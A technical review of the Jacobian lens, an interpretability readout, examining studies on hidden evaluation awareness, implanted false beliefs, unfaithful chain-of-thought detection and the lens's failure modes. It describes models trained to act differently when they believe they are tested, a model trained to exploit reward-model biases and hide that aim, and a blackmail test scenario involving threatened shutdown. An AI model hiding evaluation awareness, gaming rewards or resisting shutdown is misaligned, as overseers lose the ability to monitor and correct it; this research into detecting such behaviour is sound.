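*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* comes closest to a fair test on free generation. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that put the sign "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but not mention being evaluated in its reasoning. The sign solves the scoring problem because it is a single known token that can appear anywhere in the reply. Fitting the lens could not have built in the sign's special meaning, because the researchers fitted it on the original model, for which the sign has no such meaning.

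How often the model writes the sign does depend on whether it thinks it is in a test. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the prompt denied one, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison. Without such hints, the model writes the sign mostly in response to the format of exam questions. It did so on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

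The researchers read the model at 11 points in the prompt, the reasoning and the reply. They tried 22 ways of scoring words about evaluation, averaged over layers 24 to 58, a range that they took from the earlier work on Claude rather than from their own labels. They compared the lens with linear probes (classifiers trained directly on the states) and with an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to answer questions about a state. All three methods worked best just before the reasoning began. The table sets the lens's AUC scores at that point, familiar from the previous section, beside those of the best probe and the best oracle readout:

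| Benchmark | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary chats) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The lens has the best median, but the BBH result shows the need for a text-only baseline. Every BBH prompt in the test begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, far better than any method in the table. Without BBH, the lens's median falls to 0.657. Picking the best of 22 scores at the best of 11 points probably also inflates the lens's figures.

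The best point to take a reading is before the model has written anything, when the reading depends only on the prompt, as it does with a fill-in-the-blank prompt. Later points in the reply are harder to judge because the researchers could use them only if the sign hadn't yet appeared, which left fewer and less balanced cases.

Gurnee and colleagues report a more encouraging result on Claude. In some alignment evaluations, the readouts contained "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out otherwise hidden malicious behaviour. This is good evidence that such words can appear and matter, but it doesn't show how often a model recognises a test without the words appearing, which the AUC partly measures.

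The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its free behaviour then improved in the same situations without an interruption, even though it never wrote out those principles, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readouts. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This supports the idea that the lens tracks things a model might say, and that these affect what it does even when it doesn't say them.

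### False facts in a prompt

A readout can also be compared with a position that a model defends over several turns. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in the tag as true. They then used the Jacobian lens to look for signs that the model still treated the fact as false.

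Their score suits free text well because it doesn't require a single target word or a chosen position. They counted how many of the lens's top ten words at each generated token came from a fixed list of 50 English and Chinese terms, such as "wrong" and "mistaken", then averaged the counts over the whole response.

The original model's readouts contained many more falsity words when the fact was false. The newly trained model's readouts looked the same for false facts as for true ones. The original model would not normally write a response that accepted the false fact, so Sutradhar and Roger had it read the trained model's responses. Some of the falsity words in its readouts could come from reading such unfamiliar text. Readouts taken at the end of the tag, before any response, avoid this problem and show the same pattern. The original model averaged 0.534 falsity words there for false facts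 and 0.007 for true ones, while the trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010. Fitting a new lens on the trained model didn't change the result.

They also checked the readouts against behaviour on the same 80 facts. In each conversation, the user challenged the model's answer twice, and the model either kept to the false fact or gave it up:

| Model | Kept to the fact | AUC of the readout, fact by fact |
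|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | too few cases |
| Trained on documents | 47% | 0.47 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 55% | 0.79 |

The readout matches behaviour when models are compared with each other, since the original model shows the most falsity words and gives up the fact almost every time. Within the model trained on documents, the readout was no better than chance at predicting which facts the model would defend. The readout did predict this after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. The average readout can therefore differ greatly between two models even when it doesn't predict how either will treat a particular fact.

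Another reason for caution in treating few falsity words as evidence of belief is that training a model to go along with tagged facts makes it less likely to say "false" about them. The lens measures this tendency, which falls whether or not the model has changed its mind in any deeper sense. Sutradhar and Roger are similarly cautious about the behavioural scores after reinforcement learning, because the training rewarded nearly what those scores measure.

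The study also includes a cloze test, in which the model continues "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". But that test uses named entities, while the conversations and readouts use facts. Running the lens on a cloze version of the 80 facts would have shown whether a readout that predicts a fill-in-the-blank answer also predicts what the model defends in conversation.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

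Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and this text is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached the answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to detect unfaithful reasoning. They divide each text into five phases and average the model's states at the ends of sentences and clauses. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful text, they subtract one average from the other and find the words whose J-lens vectors are closest in direction to the difference. A simple classifier then labels new texts based on how strongly the model's states align with those words' vectors, at which layers and phases they align, and how the alignment changes.

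Across five datasets, the method reached a mean balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts) of 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is 0.5. The best competing method on each model averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. Different competitors did best on different datasets, and against the strongest one on each, the average lead on Qwen3-4B falls from 9 percentage points to about 4.

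The text-only baseline was a small language model acting as a judge, which averaged 0.575 and 0.502. The classifier's advantage over it is weak evidence that the states contain something the text doesn't, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the judge did not. On BonaFide, the dataset where the classifier did best, every text follows a misleading hint, and the label depends on whether the text discloses this. The words therefore contain the answer, and the judge's poor scores (0.581 and 0.425) show only that it was bad at finding it. A classifier trained on the words of the same texts would be a much better baseline, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

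Wang and colleagues also read the states of models that mostly hadn't written the text. Ten models produced the BonaFide reasoning, and four produced the rest. Wang and colleagues ran all of it through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded those two models' states. Both models therefore processed the same texts, but their states can't show how GPT-4o-mini, for example, arrived at its answer. The classifier probably detects how a model represents unfaithful reasoning that another model wrote. That could still be useful for monitoring, but it falls short of catching a model whose text conceals its own computation.

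### An answer that appears only on request

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found that whether a model corrects a falsehood depends heavily on what the prompt asks. They tested Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, on 25 facts, introducing the same falsehood about each fact in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got between 1 and 4 of the 25 wrong. When the prompt merely presupposed the falsehood, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France", the model accepted it 18 times.

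In 25 of the 29 errors, including all 18 presupposition errors, the true word was in the lens's top ten somewhere in the middle band. Davide and Collovà conclude that the model knows the truth and suppresses it. The readouts fit that explanation, but they would also fit simple association. The phrase "capital of France" would probably bring "Paris" into the top ten in any sentence, whether or not the model had noticed a mistake. The reply also can't be compared directly with the readout, because the user asked for a population, not a city.

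The paper says that all five versions ask the same question, but it also explains that the presupposition version asks about something else. The difference between 18 errors and 1 to 4 may therefore come from the change in question as much as from how the prompt introduces the falsehood.

The intervention is more informative. Davide and Collovà removed the J-lens direction of the false word throughout the middle band and let the model write a new reply. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none. The false word's direction clearly helps keep the error in place. It is less certain that the model had already represented "Paris" and suppressed it, because once "London" is removed, the remaining "capital of France" could be enough to produce "Paris".

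Two people judged these replies without knowing which intervention had produced them, and agreed on whether an answer was correct in 84% of cases. The automatic check, which searched for the true word, counted some false replies as corrected because they named the right entity, along with some replies that had got worse. Searching for one word is enough on a cloze prompt, but it would have given the wrong count for these replies.

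Another experiment used 124 pairs of prompts, with one risky and one harmless prompt in each. In 79 pairs, the model either complied with both prompts or cautiously refused both. The lens score, which compared words of compliance with words of caution, differed reliably between the risky and harmless prompts in 2 of 12 categories. But the prompts in each pair differ by a few words, so a classifier using only the text might separate them too.

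### One image, two questions

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a post on LessWrong, tests the same items in two formats. The author showed LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, 39 images without a lamp and asked whether each contained one. The model answered yes all 39 times. When asked instead to choose between a lamp and the object actually shown, it answered correctly for 38 of the 39 images with the options in one order and 37 with the order reversed.

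In the Jacobian-lens readout at the image positions, objects in the picture had a median rank of 16 out of 32,000 words. The absent lamp had a median rank of 111 when the question mentioned it, and absent objects that the question didn't mention had a median rank of 430. The logit lens showed the same order, with median ranks of 11, 282 and 3,142. The readouts therefore seem to reveal knowledge that is missing from the model's yes-or-no replies, but they match its forced-choice answers almost every time.

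The model also said yes for all 39 images that did contain a lamp, so its yes-or-no reply carried no information about the image and couldn't have matched any readout. It is therefore worth asking the question another way before describing a mismatch as hidden knowledge.

The same post shows a problem with interventions that a one-token answer would hide. Swapping "dog" for "cat" at the prompt and image positions changed the model's free description of a Dalmatian to a cat with black and white spots. Extending the swap to the positions where the model was writing made the model repeat "cat" over and over, because adding the "cat" vector at every step keeps pushing the model to say the word. With a fill-in-the-blank prompt, the experimenter would have seen a single "cat" and counted the edit as a success.

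Even this comparison is between two tightly constrained questions. None of the studies here tests the same items as both cloze prompts and open replies, so the size of any loss is unknown. An experimenter could start with the 2,400 paired prompts, present each one as a cloze prompt and as a chat question, keep the items that the model answers correctly both ways, and read the model's state at the end of the prompt and again just before the answer. If the concept appeared in the chat version only just before the answer, the model would probably be computing it only when the answer required it. If the concept appeared in the cloze version but at neither position in the chat version, the problem would more likely be the lens.

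## What makes a readout show wrong words, or miss what is there?

When a concept is missing from a readout, either the model never represented it or the lens failed to show it. Wrong words can come from the lens, the prompt or the person reading the list. The list looks much the same in every case, so finding the cause requires a separate check.

### Noise in the early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, most Jacobian-lens readouts are nonsense. Gurnee and colleagues measured this with excess kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest and zero when the scores follow a bell curve. It stays near zero through the early layers and starts to rise about a third of the way up. The lens's vectors also occupy few dimensions in the early layers, which limits what it can show. If they occupied only one dimension, every token's score would be a fixed multiple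 of the same number, so the lens could produce only two rankings, one the reverse of the other.

Readouts from early layers may be poor for either of two reasons. The lens may fail there, because an early state passes through more layers than a late one before it reaches the output, and a single averaged matrix may approximate that many layers poorly. Or the early layers may still be parsing the text and hold nothing the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors across layers and found that the early layers formed a distinct block, but either explanation would account for that.

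They also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the initial encoding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries, A and B:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and recorded the state $h_\ell(\alpha)$ at the country's position in every layer. They then measured how far this state lay along the line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state:

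$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\langle h_\ell(\alpha) - h_\ell(0),\; h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\rangle}{\|h_\ell(1) - h_\ell(0)\|^2}$$

In the early layers, $s_\ell$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so a mixture with 30% of country A gave a value of around 0.3. From about 38% of the model's depth, $s_\ell$ stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at a threshold value of $\alpha$. Something in the model therefore changes at about the depth where readouts become coherent. The change happens over a range of layers, with most of the sharpening between 21% and 42% of the depth.

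This gives some support to the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The early states change with the mixture, so they contain information about both countries. When the input is a single country, the lens ranks its name highly after a few layers, so early readouts aren't all noise. For an even mixture, the lens shows neither country until about 38% depth. Before that, either the model has not yet selected anything to name, or the half-strength encoding is too weak for the lens to detect.

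The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired much of the work on Claude, asked for a similar test in the first draft of their invited commentary (Dehaene and colleagues). They suggested gradually strengthening one stimulus, for example by raising an image's contrast, and checking whether its representation switches on abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues later added the mixture experiment, which instead tests how the model chooses between two competing words. Strengthening a single faint stimulus would help more here, because it would show how strong a signal the lens needs at each depth.

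Another way to test the lens is to change the target layer. Wang and Reid found that the early runs of their looped model seemed empty until they chose a nearer target. On an ordinary model, one could carry early states to a layer at 40% of the depth and then apply that layer's own Jacobian lens. If sensible words appeared, the usual lens would be at fault; otherwise, both explanations would remain possible.

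### In use but never named

Even in the middle band, a readout can miss information that the state contains. Gurnee and colleagues built linear probes for four properties of a text, including verb tense and programming language. Each probe was the difference between the average states on texts with and without the property, minus the part that J-lens vectors can express. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

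In the opposite case, telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the readout but left the Python probe almost unchanged, because the probe followed the text rather than the instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses such information by asking it, before the same passage, either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. When asked to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" appeared in none of the top-ten lists for the passage. When the question asked for the next word's part of speech, adjective-related words appeared at three positions. Tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone gave similar results. The predicted words always fitted the property. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

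Some of the increase may come from the question itself. Asking about parts of speech could make "noun", "verb" and "adjective" all appear in the readout, regardless of which is correct for the passage. Counting how often the wrong labels appear would show how large this effect is. The test also counts only the property's name, so it would treat a readout containing "yesterday" and "ago" as missing the past tense.

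Line lengths give stronger evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model. To break lines at a consistent width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Across 11 passages, the readouts showed almost no numbers when Sonnet 4.5 just continued the text, although it broke the lines at about the right place. Numbers appeared when it had to report the length of a line, and at even more positions when it had to give only the first letter of that number. The swap that changed the reported length from 46 to 65 also changed the first letter but not the line breaks, so the model was breaking lines using a count that the lens didn't show.

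The absence of a word from a readout is not evidence that the model isn't representing the concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator the lens's readouts for a conversation in which a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The investigator had to decide whether Opus had represented the user as Russian before reaching the word "vodka". It found no Russian-related words in the earlier readouts and answered no. A more compute-intensive method, which trains a model to describe states in prose, had indicated that Opus had done so. The benchmark assumes that this method was right, but even if it was wrong, the missing words couldn't justify a confident "no".

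Sometimes a readout shows a concept under a different word, so a search for the expected word misses it. When Gurnee and colleagues split Sonnet 4.5's states into J-lens vectors on the calculation $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the number 2 never appeared, but "doubled" did. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70. Replacing 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, although the model needs both numbers. The model apparently adds them using directions that the lens doesn't show.

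### Looking in the wrong place

A concept can also be missing from one position and present at the next. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words and checked which of them were in the readout's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared anywhere in the middle band of layers, and only one or two at a single layer. Older words had dropped out, but the model could still retrieve them because attention has access to the positions where they first appeared.

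In another experiment, the model copied a sentence about a crookedly hung painting while thinking about citrus fruits and working out $3^2 - 2$. Fruit appeared in the readout at "ook", part of "crookedly", and the result of the calculation appeared at "on". At tokens where one task was visible, the other was visible only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts. Anyone who checked the readout at a single token would probably have concluded that the model was doing only one of the tasks.

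Reading several positions and layers reduces this risk, but a control word then needs as many chances to appear as the word of interest.

### Words that come from the prompt

In the same copying task, Gurnee and colleagues varied what the prompt said about a concept. Merely mentioning the concept brought it to the top of some readout almost as often as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model *not* to think about it made little difference. Among prompts that mentioned the concept, only those that described it as irrelevant to the task had a rate well below that of a bare mention. The rate was about zero when the prompt didn't mention the concept.

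Mentioning a concept in the prompt probably does activate it, so a readout that shows the concept's word isn't wrong. But the word isn't evidence that the model is following the instruction or reasoning about the concept. A prompt that only mentions the concept is therefore a better control than one that leaves it out.

A lens's score also needs to be compared with a text-only baseline. One test on Qwen2.5-7B used a lens to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. On new examples, the lens scored 0.746 and a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the lens was better than counting words.

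A readout can also show wrong words because they are associated with words the model has read. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", its readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words of a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them had entered the top 25 at some layer by the time the model had read the first few, including many it had not yet read. Finding "whale" in the readout therefore doesn't show that the list contains that word.

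For the same reason, the number of words is a poor guide to the number of ideas. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. Dehaene and Naccache objected that several words may describe one object or scene, which would inflate the count. In an update to that commentary, Dehaene and colleagues cite the list experiments as evidence that the model holds only about six coherent ideas in total, and one or two per layer.

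False alarms are a particular problem when the concept is rare. Gurnee and colleagues scored readouts for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was in a test, by comparing the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" with those of 100 unrelated words. Another interpretability method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, or 0.2%. This score distinguished flagged from unflagged positions with an AUC of 0.853. A threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions and 20% of the others would raise about 158 correct alarms and 18,760 false ones, so more than 99% of the alarms would be false. A conversation about novels could easily raise the score for "fictional".

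Comparing matched prompts is a better test of what the score measures. Gurnee and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like real use while keeping the task the same, so subject matter can't easily explain a difference in scores. The average score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

### Uneven normalisation gains

The learned gains in the final normalisation can be very uneven. In Gemma 4 31B, they shrink some directions about 30 times more than others. If two coordinates of a final state have gains of 1 and 1/30, and the unembedding gives them equal weight, a shift of 30 in the second affects the scores no more than a shift of 1 in the first.

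The standard readout includes the gains, so it accounts for this. Studying $J_\ell$ without them causes problems, for example when counting how many dimensions matter at each layer. In Gemma, a few directions then seem to account for nearly all the variation, but pushing the model's state along them barely changes the output. Applying the gains before measuring corrects this, and leaving out the eight most extreme coordinates has a similar effect.

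Transport checks need the same correction. A map could score well on $R^2$ or cosine similarity by predicting a few large coordinates that barely affect the model's output, while mispredicting the smaller coordinates that determine the next word. Scoring the states after applying the gains, or comparing the logits directly, would reveal this.

Even with the gains included, Gemma's early layers look more alike than they should. Their strongest directions slightly raise the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which rarely occur in real text. These directions matter much less if we measure how they change the probabilities of words the model might produce. Some of the collapse in Sonnet 4.5's early layers could have the same cause, because the dimension count covers the whole vocabulary. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

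### A few very large Jacobians

A single prompt can dominate an average. Suppose a small movement along some direction raises the score of "Mars" by 1 on 99 prompts and lowers it by 150 on one. The median effect is 1, but the mean is −0.51, so the averaged Jacobian associates the direction with less "Mars" even though moving along it raises the score on 99% of the prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues found such outliers among both positions and prompts. They tried using medians, which made little difference on Sonnet 4.5, and considered excluding positions where the state vector had an unusually large norm and prompts whose whole Jacobian was unusually large. On GPT-2, skipping the first positions greatly improved the lens, so a method that works on one model may not be reliable on another.

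Excluding outliers by counting standard deviations can fail on a small corpus, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. Among $n$ values, none can be more than

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

sample standard deviations above the mean. For ten prompts, the limit is 2.85. A rule that removes everything more than three standard deviations above the mean would therefore never remove anything, even if nine Jacobians had size 1 and the tenth had size 1,000. This matters in practice because ten prompts are otherwise enough for a useful lens on Sonnet 4.5.

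It is safer to fit a separate lens on each half of the corpus and apply both to the same states. If their top words differ, the average depends too much on which prompts it includes.

### Inputs unlike the fitting corpus

The lens for Sonnet 4.5 is an average over 128-token sequences of ordinary text, but Gurnee and colleagues also apply it to code, a protein sequence and conversations of up to about eight thousand tokens. The average contains no information about how a state affects words a thousand tokens later.

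Unusual states can also change how much the later layers contribute. Layers typically normalise the state before using it. If a state is twice as long as usual, the same nudge changes the next layer's normalised input by half as much, but the residual stream still carries the nudge forward in full. The true Jacobian for that state is then closer to the identity than the average Jacobian is, so the lens overstates the later layers' contribution.

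It is unclear how often this spoils a readout. The lens worked on the protein sequence and the face drawn in text characters, but Gurnee and colleagues chose those examples as illustrations. Their comparison of fitting corpora doesn't show how the lens performs on inputs unlike any of those corpora, and there seems to be no published test that does.

A test of whether the fitting corpus causes a lens's errors would use prompts unlike that corpus, with known intermediate concepts. If a lens fitted on texts similar to the prompts found those concepts and the standard lens didn't, the corpus would be the problem. Without known concepts, researchers can still nudge the model's state on a new input and check whether the averaged Jacobian predicts the effect.

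### Picking the telling word

A list of 25 words often contains something suggestive. In one test scenario, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Just before the model replied, its readouts included "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder" and "solution". A report that quoted only "leverage" would suggest that the model was considering blackmail, or something much worse if it quoted only "murder". Without intervention, the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs on prompts of this kind. The words could reflect a plan, or how the model classified the story in the prompt.

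When the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept, "damn" reached the top five words in the readout in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for its base model. It never appeared when the prompt told either model to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model notices its failure to suppress the thought, but they acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce the word. Comparing successful and failed attempts at suppression would help distinguish these explanations, but suppression almost never succeeded with these prompts. The comparison would need prompts that call the concept irrelevant, which work better.

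Knowing what to look for also makes a readout seem clearer than it is. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the readout's top 25 words at the start of replies, even on unrelated questions, but never did for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The comparison is good evidence that training left a trace. But most of the other top words were ordinary, such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and the researchers already knew the hidden aim. An auditor who didn't might have overlooked both words.

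An intervention can show whether the words selected from a readout affect the model's behavior. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles on request. From the words that rose most in its readouts, they picked 176 related to ethics and reflection. Removing those words' directions raised a dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, close to the 0.25 before training, but had no effect on the original model. Removing the directions of 176 other words that had risen would show whether the effect is specific to the words they picked.

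*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says in its limitations section that some readouts make no sense even in the middle band, and that nobody has systematically measured how often this happens. It adds that a readout doesn't show how its words relate to one another. If a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, the reader has to infer that spiders have eight legs.

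Gurnee and colleagues advise automated auditors to look for families of related words and to trust ideas that recur across layers or nearby positions. The auditors in their test could follow only part of this advice because the tool showed only one layer.

Even if nobody chose the words in advance, a researcher can shuffle the readouts from several prompts and ask a second person to match each readout to its prompt. If the second person does no better than chance, the readouts probably contain less information about the prompts than they seemed to.

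### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in the first third of the layers | The lens fails, or there is nothing to name yet | Use a nearer target layer |
| The model uses a property that the readout never names | The information lies outside the J-lens directions | Train a probe, or ask the model to name the property |
| A concept is missing at one position | Other content has displaced it | Read nearby positions and other layers |
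| A word from the prompt ranks high | The prompt mentioned it | Compare with a bare mention and a text-only classifier |
| Many related words appear together | One category activates its members | Count members that the text never mentions |
| A few directions seem to dominate a layer | Uneven normalisation gains | Apply the gains before measuring |
| The top words depend on which prompts built the lens | Outlier positions or very large Jacobians | Fit a lens on each half of the corpus |
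| The readout fails on an unusual kind of input | The fitting corpus contained nothing similar | Refit on similar texts with known intermediates |
| One striking word stands out in a mixed list | Selective reading | Fix the words in advance, or match shuffled lists |
| The same common words top every list | Missing offset | Subtract the average state |
| The answer appears before the intermediate step | Skipping ahead | Change the question so that the likeliest guess is wrong |
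| Only "phot" appears for "photosynthesis" | The concept has no single token | Use a lens that covers longer words and phrases |
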